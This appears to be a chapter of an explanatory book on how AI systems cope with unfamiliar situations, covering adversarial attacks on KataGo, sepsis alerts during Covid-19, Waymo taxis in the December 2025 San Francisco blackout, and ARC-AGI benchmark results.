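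The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not use a ring. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' plain-language account, explains that the attacker leads KataGo to offer two stones for no good reason. The attacker takes them, and KataGo cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This lets the attacker rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo had trained with the rule against repetition, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

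### Why training on the known attack was not enough

Each defence worked well against the attack it was built for. Wu added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 version to KataGo's training. The gift attack's win rate then fell from 91% against that version to 0% against the May 2024 version, at 512 visits. The ring attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, at 4,096 visits. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo also continued to resist attackers from earlier rounds.

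KataGo did not apply what it had learned to new rings. The attackers varied the ring's size, its place on the board and the shape of the stones inside. These differences are minor to a human player, and anyone who knows how to stop one version can almost certainly stop the others, but KataGo needed more training for each. Similarly, the SCAN networks learned a few combinations with "jump" but did not immediately apply the word everywhere.

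The defences did make attacks harder. Two separately trained attackers could beat the nine-round version at low search but won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think KataGo might learn the general rule if varied attacks could be generated with less computing power, but they have not shown that this works.

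The researchers mostly rule out the type of network as the cause of the vulnerability and regard self-play as a likely one. In their transformer experiments, more self-play made the program stronger but also more vulnerable to the original attacker. They suggest training the program against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself, which might expose such weaknesses earlier.

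The newest program in these tests dates from May 2024, when KataGo was already moving to a larger network that the researchers did not attack. The win rates therefore don't show how vulnerable the current version is. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites the original result alongside MADRID, a method that searches for situations a program handles badly and does not require training an attacker, but it reports no new tests on Go.

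### A missing concept or a determined opponent

One explanation is that KataGo lacked a concept that beginners have, that a ring of stones can die like any other group, and that its skill hid this gap. The ring attacks fit this explanation well because they work on several programs and two types of network, a person can learn them from examples, and the transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11 × 11 board. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, points out that two of the later attacks still target rings and thinks the particular variant matters little. But the defended versions handle many rings correctly, so saying that they lack the concept may be too strong, and the explanation does not account for the gift attack.

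The other explanation is that any player will lose to an opponent who is free to search for weak points, because nobody can play Go perfectly. The attacker also had a million practice games against a program that never changed and would reveal its likely reply to any move, and no human champion has faced an opponent with comparable advantages.

This second argument explains why a search was likely to find a weakness, but not why the weakness was so simple that amateurs can see the danger and avoid it. The attacker's training explains how the weakness was found, but gaps in self-play better explain why it existed.

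Tseng and colleagues propose a standard for comparing programs with people. An observer who knows the whole game picks the moments when a human of ordinary skill takes over from the program. If the human would consistently and deliberately do much better, the program is not "human-robust". KataGo fails this test, since an amateur could save the ring. The test slightly favors the human, because being asked to step in at a particular moment is a hint that something is wrong.

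A fairer comparison would give people who have never heard of the attack a mixture of ordinary and dangerous positions, without saying which are which. It would also need an attacker trained against human play. The existing attacker chose its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, so its losses to them do not show that people have no exploitable weaknesses. Since an attacker could not play a million games against one person, researchers could train it against a program that imitates human players and then test its best strategies on people.

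The people would also learn as they played, and whoever designed the comparison would have to decide whether to allow that. Someone who lost a large ring once would probably watch for rings in the next game. KataGo's parameters stay fixed between games, so it can lose to the same strategy repeatedly until its developers retrain it. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that would update the program while an attacker is still probing it, but they did not test any.

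## Hospital alerts in the pandemic and driverless taxis in a power cut

An attacker had to search hard for positions that KataGo misjudged, but software used outside a game can meet unfamiliar situations without any attacker, because the world changes. In the spring of 2020, Covid-19 changed who was in American hospitals within about three weeks. A widely used alert system went on scoring patients as before and gave no sign that anything was unusual, so nurses had to point it out. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco while hundreds of driverless taxis were on the road. Many of the taxis signalled that they were having difficulty, but too many did so at once.

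### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of Covid-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many US hospitals use software to look for the first signs. One of the most common products comes from Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records. It computes a score from each patient's record and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a penalised regression with fixed coefficients. It multiplied each item from the record by a weight and added up the results. The weights were set during training and did not change afterwards.

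Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the sepsis model's alerts between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' data by the week of the first Covid-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
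| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were gone. Wong and colleagues think this and the severe illness of those who remained can explain the higher share. The missing patients alone cannot explain it, because even if the model would have flagged none of them, there would have been only 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, or 14%. There were actually 410 more, so the patients now in hospital were setting off alerts that the earlier ones had not.

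The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital's committee for clinical AI, which one of them chairs, made the decision. They call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that had once suggested a bacterial infection might now mean Covid-19.

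That would be concept shift, but the alert counts don't establish it. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they note that more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died. An alert could correctly identify such a patient as in danger but still not help the nurse, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. Independent evaluations also found that the first version of the model performed poorly in general, so the pandemic may not have caused every false alarm.

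On either account, people noticed the problem, but the model had no way to flag it. A weighted sum produces a score for any record it receives, and this one had no separate output for records unlike the training data. The nurses could compare the scores with the patients in front of them. They and the committee, rather than the model, then adapted by switching the alerts off.

### The same test with fewer sick patients

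An alert can become less trustworthy even if the disease and the test stay exactly the same. Take a test with 80% sensitivity, which means that it flags 80% of the patients who are ill, and 90% specificity, which means that it stays silent for 90% of those who are not. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, it would do the following:

| | 10% of patients ill | 2% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 20 |
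| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | 14% |

If *p* is the share of patients who are ill, the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

This is label shift, as with the spam filter and the phrase "invoice attached". The total number of alarms falls from 170 to 114, so a manager who only counted alarms might think things had improved, even though six out of seven of the 114 are false.

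Real sepsis models can have error rates like these. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and only 14.5% of its alerts were correct. If 10% of the stays had involved sepsis, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 36% of the alerts would have been correct.

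A model can therefore do well in a study and still exhaust staff with false alerts. Researchers often report the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sepsis patient a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis. That figure doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, but the share of alerts that are correct does.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, built from decision trees and trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a test on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems. The model had an 82% to 92% chance of ranking a patient with sepsis above one without it. That is good, but performance varied a lot between institutions and most alerts were still false. The researchers recommend that hospitals check the model on their own patients, even though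 it was trained on their data, and find ways to silence alerts.

### Confidence far from the training data

A hospital can use automatic warnings instead of waiting for its nurses to complain. The simplest uses the model's confidence. Most classifiers give a probability with each answer, and a developer can send any case near 50% to a person. This works for borderline cases, but the model may give an unfamiliar case a probability far from 50%, and that case would not be sent to a person.

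Take a toy model that estimates the probability of infection from a patient's temperature *T*, in degrees Celsius:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(T-38.5)}}$$

The formula gives 50% at 38.5 degrees and 88% at 39.5. If the hospital then buys thermometers that report in Fahrenheit, a healthy patient's reading of 98.6 gives a result indistinguishable from 100%. The model's confidence grows as readings move away from its 50% point, even where it had no training examples, so the strangest readings get the most confident answers. Large networks commonly use a similar formula to produce their probabilities, and their size doesn't prevent this overconfidence. KataGo, for example, was 99% confident of winning games it was losing.

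Some developers train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This can help where the training data allows the models to differ. But ten versions of the thermometer formula with slightly different weights would all make the same confident prediction for a reading of 98.6, so this method would give no warning.

### A model of what is usual

Another method measures how unusual the input is, without using the prediction. The developer fits a second model to the training inputs and flags any new input to which this model assigns a low probability. If temperatures in the training data averaged 37 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 98.6 is more than 60 standard deviations away, so the detector flags it.

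A record with many measurements can be highly probable and still abnormal. Suppose each patient's record has 1,000 independent measurements that follow bell curves. The most probable record is exactly average on all 1,000, but no such patient exists. Real patients differ a little from the average on most measurements, and together these differences put them about 32 standard deviations (the square root of 1,000) from the all-average record, almost always between 29 and 34. If a software fault filled every field with its average value, the detector would rate the resulting record as the most normal possible. The detector can catch this fault if it flags records that are too close to the average as well as those that are too far from it.

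Changes that look minor but greatly affect a model's performance are harder to deal with. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* lists several. A network that looked for hip fractures in X-rays relied on the scanner's model and brand, and it did much worse when researchers compared patients who matched on such details. The specificity of a commercial network for detecting melanoma differed by up to 40% depending on whether a surgeon had marked the skin with ink. A dermatologist would ignore the ink, and a detector of unfamiliar images tuned to the general look of skin photographs might also fail to flag it.

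In other cases, nothing in the data looks unusual. One study in the supplement found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, when a doctor ordered the test was more useful to a predictive model than the result. If a hospital starts ordering one of these tests routinely, the timing no longer means what it did, even though every value is ordinary. Similarly, the record of an early Covid-19 patient with a fever and laboured breathing could have resembled that of someone with flu.

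### Tests on the stream of cases

A drift test compares recent cases as a group with a reference period, using the inputs, the model's scores or the number of alerts. It looks at groups because a hundred more patients with fever than usual would be evidence that something has changed, while a single patient with a fever is not.

In Wong and colleagues' figures, the daily number of alerts ranged from 863 to 983 in the eight weeks before the first Covid-19 case and the week of the case itself, and the share of patients flagged ranged from 8.5% to 9.6%. One week later, the number of alerts was still within its earlier range, at 911 a day, but the share had risen to 10.6%, more than three standard deviations above its average for the earlier weeks. A test on the share would have raised a warning that week, one week before a test on the number of alerts and three weeks before Michigan's nurses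 got the alerts paused.

Such a change is easier to detect in hindsight and with data from 24 hospitals combined. A single hospital with 300 patients, of whom the model usually flags 9%, can expect about 27 alerts a day, give or take five. A rise to 10.6% would mean 32 alerts, which is within the normal variation. A rise to 21% would mean 63, which would be obvious, but by then the nurses would have noticed too. Testing more quantities doesn't solve the problem. If a hospital runs 100 tests a week and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get about five warnings a week when nothing is wrong.

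Drift tests suit abrupt changes that affect every record. In one case from the supplement, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly became less accurate when the hospital replaced its CareVue records software with MetaVision, which stored the same measurements slightly differently. After researchers adjusted the inputs, the model worked with both systems.

A drift test also can't show whether a change has harmed the predictions. To find out, the hospital needs to compare them with what happened to the patients, which takes time, and the recorded outcomes may have drifted too. When US authorities introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, presumably without any such change in the patients. The alerts also affect the outcomes. If a nurse acts on a correct alert and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks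 like a false alarm.

Finlayson and colleagues therefore want hospitals to combine automatic monitoring with reports from staff. They suggest that a committee track the model's inputs, accuracy and confidence, and that clinicians have an easy way to report predictions they disagree with. Complaints like the nurses' would then be part of the detection system, but this works only while staff still trust their own judgement over the software's. The paper's supplement cites evidence that radiologists became worse at finding disease on mammograms when they relied too heavily on computer assistance.

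### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its two state regulators, that 829 of its taxis were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

The developers had planned for dark traffic lights. The cars treat them as four-way stops, where each driver halts and then crosses in turn. In some cases a car also sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a company blog post, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. It does not give the number of crossings that needed confirmation, so nobody outside the company can tell how often the cars managed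 without help.

Waymo reported no notable problems in the first few hours, but according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a Waymo car was blocking traffic when the first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., and firefighters had to spend time moving it. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal, the answers slowed down, and cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

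During the outage, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. One car could stop several times, though some accounts report the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo initially claimed that the figure was confidential, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) described its silence in early January. The company has since pointed out that not all the stops were at dark traffic lights and that some were due to ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Somebody had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

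Some stops had worse effects than a two-minute delay at a junction. One car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) recounts that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, was texting Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine at 5:46 p.m. SFMTA counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It also admits that city records can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, which held up human drivers too.

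### Why the requests piled up

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for its entire fleet (CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the outage, or about 36 for each assistant. The assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

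That may be plenty when cars get into difficulty at different times and for unrelated reasons, but a power cut puts hundreds of them in difficulty at once. If each request takes a minute to answer, 50 simultaneous requests can all be answered within a minute, but with 800, the last car waits more than 11 minutes, probably in a traffic lane. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately.

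The cars were familiar with dark traffic lights, but the outage shifted their inputs from a mix in which such lights were rare to one in which they were everywhere. The software in each car could handle most of them, but Waymo's staffing failed because the company had matched it to the usual rate of requests. Two days after the outage, Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

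CBS News gave another explanation, that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network went down. In its filing, Waymo doesn't mention lost connections and attributes the long waits to the backlog. A backlog also fits the timing better, because the trouble was worst about five hours after the first lights went out.

### One message to the whole fleet

Waymo made two changes to reduce the backlog. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can step in sooner. A similar drift test, counting sepsis alerts instead of cars' requests, could have helped the hospitals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, giving every car there the context to cross dark junctions with fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said at the hearing that cars in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance"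 at dark lights (Frances Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

The second change makes much better use of human judgement, because one person can tell every car in the district whether the power is out. But nobody checks the individual crossings any more. Whether the change is an improvement overall depends on how often the assistants used to tell a car to stay where it was, and Waymo's accounts of the outage do not include that figure.

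People did most of the adapting in this episode. Engineers had written the rule for dark traffic lights in advance, assistants answered the questions it left open, managers took the cars off the road, and engineers then changed the software. A human taxi driver would probably have stopped hesitating after three or four dark junctions, but the filing does not describe the cars learning anything from their first thousand that would have reduced their need for assistance at the next thousand.

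The fix is also specific to power cuts. An earthquake could block roads, damage bridges and knock out phone networks, and a message about traffic lights wouldn't cover those problems. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). San Francisco has asked the state to make companies write emergency plans and rehearse them with the city. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would increase capacity.

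### When stopping is safe

Handing over to a person is a sensible response to an unfamiliar situation, but how much harm it does depends on what happens in the meantime. When Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts, nurses and doctors lost whatever benefit the alerts had brought, but they went on examining patients as they had before the software existed. A taxi that stops in a junction is an obstacle until somebody moves it, so the cars that stopped as a precaution during the power cut together created a hazard for the city.

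The nurses were at the bedside and had their own evidence, so they could contradict a confident model, whereas Waymo's assistants usually got involved when a car requested help. Waiting for requests works well if the car's software reliably detects when it needs help, which it often did at traffic lights that had lost power. A system like the 2020 sepsis model never signals doubt, so a help centre that waited for its requests would have received none.

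Waymo's cars have not always requested help when they should have. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,900 of them because the software had repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones on freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. One couple told CBS that their taxi sped up while driving through a construction zone with police in pursuit. The failure came earlier than in the power cut, because the software did not treat the situation as calling for caution.

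Waymo took corrective action after those incidents, but in November three of its taxis entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the other state regulator, then barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state until it can show that it has solved the problem. As with KataGo and the ring attacks, fixes for known failures did not prevent new ones. Something similar happened with flooding. Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were driving into flooded streets, and on 18 November it paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck in a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

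## Grid puzzles made to be new: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet designed his grid puzzles so that each one would be new to the software, which is hard to judge for real events such as a pandemic or a power cut. He published the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For five years, ordinary people easily beat the best AI systems on it. In 2026 the best laboratory models passed 90% on both that set and ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from March 2025. The dispute now is over how new the puzzles still were to those models.

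### A puzzle worked through

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets another input and has to produce its output. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours. Here is a much smaller, invented puzzle in the same format, with dots for empty cells:

```
Pair 1             Pair 2             Test
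R . .    . . .     . B .    . . .     Y . .
. . . -> . . .     . . G -> . . .     R . . -> ?
. . .    R . .     . . .    . B G     . . .
```

Both pairs fit the rule that colored cells fall to the bottom of the grid. The first pair, in which a red cell moves from the top left corner to the bottom left, also fits flipping the grid upside down. The second pair rules out flipping, because that would leave the green cell in the middle row, and it ends up at the bottom. In the test, the red cell falls to the bottom row and the yellow cell lands on top of it, in the middle row.

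"Move every coloured cell to the bottom row" also fits both pairs, but in the test it would put two cells in the same square. People rarely consider this rule because they think of the cells as solid objects. Chollet lists the prior knowledge of this kind that the puzzles assume. Solvers need to know that objects hold together, persist when partly hidden, and affect each other by contact. They also need to count to about ten, recognise symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside, and perhaps interpret a change as someone pursuing a goal. Children have most of this knowledge by the age of four. The puzzles don't require language or facts about the world.

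The solver has two attempts to get the size of the output grid and every cell right. ARC-AGI-2 keeps this format but combines several rules in one puzzle. In a version of the invented example, cells might fall or rise depending on the colour of a frame around the grid. One real puzzle includes a key of coloured rectangles with holes in them, and a shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

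### Hidden puzzles and human solvers

ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public puzzles and two hidden sets of 100, one private and one semi-private. Competitors' programs run on the private set without internet access. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that Chollet co-founded, tests commercial models on the semi-private set. It has never published those puzzles, but it has to send them to the companies' servers, so they could leak. Each hidden set of ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles.

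Some of the puzzles were not hard for machines, even though they were kept secret. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programs entered in the first competition, in 2020, between them solved 49% of the private set, mostly by brute force. The organisers had also reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private puzzles over the years, and each score revealed a little about the puzzles.

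For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested 407 people, who typically took a little over two minutes to solve a test grid. It kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, which guaranteed that the common statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 would be true of the group. Averaged over the puzzles, 75% of individual attempts succeeded, so a model that scores above 90% probably does better than the typical participant.

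### The scores from 2020 to 2026

Competition entries run under tight limits on computing power, so they are not comparable with laboratories' models. These are the winning entries, scored on the private sets:

| Year | Winner | Main method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | icecuber | Search over programs | 20% | |
| 2024 | the ARChitects | Retraining on each puzzle | 53.5% | |
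| 2025 | NVARC | Retraining on each puzzle | | 24% |

Another team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% in 2024 but kept its code secret and so could not win.

ARC Prize measured the following scores for laboratories' models on the semi-private sets:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o, without extended reasoning | 5% | |
| 2024 | o1-preview | 18% | |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% | |
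| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% | |
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 53% | 3.0% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | | 31% |

Since 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI have also published ARC scores of their own, which the table leaves out.

Making models bigger did little to raise scores at first. Laboratories scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet GPT-4o solved only 5% of the puzzles. The later gains came with test-time adaptation, in which a system searches, retrains or reasons while it works on a new puzzle.

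### Searching for a program

The 2020 winner treated each puzzle as a request for a short computer program:

1. The developer writes a library of basic operations, such as "flip", "rotate" and "let cells fall".
2. The solver strings these operations together into candidate programs.
3. It runs every candidate on the example inputs and discards those that give a wrong output.
4. It runs a surviving program on the test input.

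In the invented puzzle, "flip" works on the first pair but not the second, while "let cells fall" works on both. Finding the right program is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 100 operations to choose from, there are 10,000 two-step programs and 100 million four-step programs.

A language model can make better guesses about which program solves a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples, and had the model debug the most promising ones. This solved 43% of the semi-private puzzles, compared with 5% when GPT-4o answered directly. Both results used the same trained model, so training can't explain the difference. Marcus could fairly point out that ordinary software checked the programs.

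The finished program is new, but it is built from operations supplied by the developer or drawn from the Python code in the language model's training data. This method also helps detect failures, because finding no program that fits the examples is evidence that the solver has failed. It doesn't catch every failure, since a program can fit every example and still be wrong on the test.

### Retraining on the puzzle's own examples

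The winners of 2024 and 2025 changed the network's parameters for every puzzle. *ARC Prize 2024* describes the general method, known as test-time training:

1. Before the competition, the team trains a network on a large number of grid puzzles.
2. When a new puzzle arrives, the software makes many variants of its examples, for instance by rotating or recolouring them.
3. It fine-tunes a copy of the network on those variants.
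4. The copy predicts the output grid directly, without writing a program.

The ARChitects also preferred proposed answers that stayed the same when they transformed the puzzle. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) traces the idea of adjusting parameters for a single case back to 1992.

As of late 2024, no network that predicted grids directly with fixed parameters had scored above 11% on ARC-AGI-1, so the extra training on about three examples made a large difference. But the networks that received this extra training had also been trained on puzzles of the same kind beforehand. One public collection provided 400,000 additional puzzles, and a separate program could generate unlimited new examples for each of the 400 public training puzzles.

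CompressARC, a small network by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts each puzzle with random parameters and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on one graphics card, looking for the most compact description of the grids. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. The network has its designers' assumptions built in, but it has no earlier puzzles to draw on. Its results are therefore the clearest evidence here that a network can work out a new rule from a handful of examples, though only for the easier puzzles.

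### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models such as o3 adapt to a new puzzle without changing their parameters. The model proposes a rule in words, tests it on the examples, and tries another if it doesn't fit. The length of this reasoning varies widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens, while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

Chollet argued in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that earlier language models stored millions of small programs and fetched the one that matched the prompt. A new puzzle requires a new combination of them, and he thought o3 found such combinations by searching through possible chains of reasoning. This was a guess, because OpenAI had not published how o3 worked. He called the result a "genuine breakthrough" but did not consider o3 to be AGI.

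Chollet noted that a plan in ordinary words needs another model to judge it, and that this judgement may fail on unfamiliar material, whereas a computer can check a Python program by running it and comparing its output with the right grid. He also thought o3 depended on examples of reasoning that people had written and labelled. So even if he is right about the search, o3 learned both its building blocks and how to combine them from training.

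Long reasoning can be a sign that a puzzle is hard for a model. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 answered only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at its highest setting, and the answers that took longest were more often wrong. A user could therefore be more doubtful of slow answers, but the test did not show that the model itself was.

### What o3 cost

ARC Prize now puts o3-preview's cost at $26 per puzzle for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher one, while paying a person cost about $5. All the prices for o3-preview are estimates, because OpenAI never sold that version and ARC Prize had to use other models' prices per token. *ARC-AGI-2* gives $200 and $20,000. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reported a cost of $6,677 for running the 400 public puzzles at the lower setting, and ARC Prize's table now shows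 ten times as much.

The token counts are more reliable, and they show that the extra money went to more samples per puzzle rather than longer ones. At the lower setting, o3-preview produced 33.5 million tokens for 100 puzzles with six samples each, or about 56,000 tokens per sample. At the higher setting, it produced 5.7 billion tokens with 1,024 samples per puzzle, which is also about 56,000 per sample. The higher setting used about 170 times as many samples and scored 12 percentage points higher.

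*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the cost per puzzle then fell 390-fold within a year, mostly because systems ran fewer attempts in parallel.

### Better reasoning or more practice?

ARC Prize itself suspects that high scores partly reflect practice. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a laboratory could prepare a model for such puzzles. The model invents puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the laboratory trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover the range of likely rules densely. A hidden puzzle would then be of a familiar kind, like a new grammar for Lake and Baroni's network, and would require only what Chollet calls local generalisation.

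The foundation believes that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is a remark in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of plain numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model wrote of "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match the colours ARC displays for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC material, which is hardly surprising because the public puzzles have been online since 2019. It isn't evidence that the model trained on millions of artificial puzzles. Chollet and colleagues concede that they can't measure how much such exposure raised the scores.

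OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, which was within the rules because those puzzles are meant for practice. The released o3, which OpenAI says it did not train directly on the puzzles, scored 53% at its medium setting. O3-preview's higher score may not be due to practice alone, because the released version was also a different model and used less computing power per puzzle. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3-preview without the puzzle training, which would have been the proper comparison.

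The released version of o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, which also fits the practice explanation. Only the rules had changed, not the format, yet almost none of its skill on the old puzzles carried over. However, the new puzzles are harder for people too, who take about ten times as long on them as on the old ones, ARC Prize estimates.

Practice can't be the whole explanation, because program search improved the results of an unchanged GPT-4o, and CompressARC solved some puzzles with no practice at all. ARC Prize also reports that language models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, although their developers had the same access to the public puzzles as everyone else. But a laboratory that trained on worked solutions would mainly improve its reasoning models, so the gap between those and other models fits either explanation.

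The falling cost is just as ambiguous. A model may need fewer attempts to find the rule because it reasons better or because it has practised on many similar rules.

In December 2024, Chollet stressed that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. By January 2026, he and his colleagues were stressing that reasoning models adapt only where they already have plenty of relevant knowledge. The two statements are compatible, and together they fit the evidence better than either extreme does. Current models do work out rules that they have not stored, but nobody outside the laboratories knows how much those rules differ from the ones the models were trained on. To find out, ARC Prize recommends hidden tests that differ in kind from all the public examples. The interactive third version of its benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is an attempt at such a test.

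### A solver with no training data

In 2026, Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, presented AlexNot, which has no neural network. It is close to the design that Chollet sketched in 2019. AlexNot evolves candidate programs, preferring those that describe the examples most compactly, and hand-written detectors for things like symmetry suggest where to look. It makes a useful comparison of cost on ARC-AGI-2:

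| System | Puzzles and source of the score | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium setting | Semi-private, ARC Prize | 3% | $2.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC Prize | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a harness by the company Poetiq | ARC Prize | 54% | $31 |
| NVARC | Private, competition | 24% | $0.20 |
| AlexNot | Public, its developers | 13% | $0.000035 |

A dollar pays for five puzzles with NVARC and more than 28,000 with AlexNot. Not every solver that uses hand-written rules is this cheap to run. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes one that spent 3,840 seconds on each puzzle, compared with AlexNot's 30 seconds of processor time. It solved 110 of the 400 puzzles in a public ARC-AGI-1 set.

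AlexNot's 13% comes from public puzzles, which its developers could study while they wrote the detectors. Some of the credit may therefore belong to the programmers, as with Evans's ANALOGY program in the 1960s. A result on hidden puzzles partly addresses this concern. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.5% on the competition leaderboard. NVARC's winning score was 24%, but on a different hidden set, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, AlexNot probably solved some hidden puzzles that NVARC could not.

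## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

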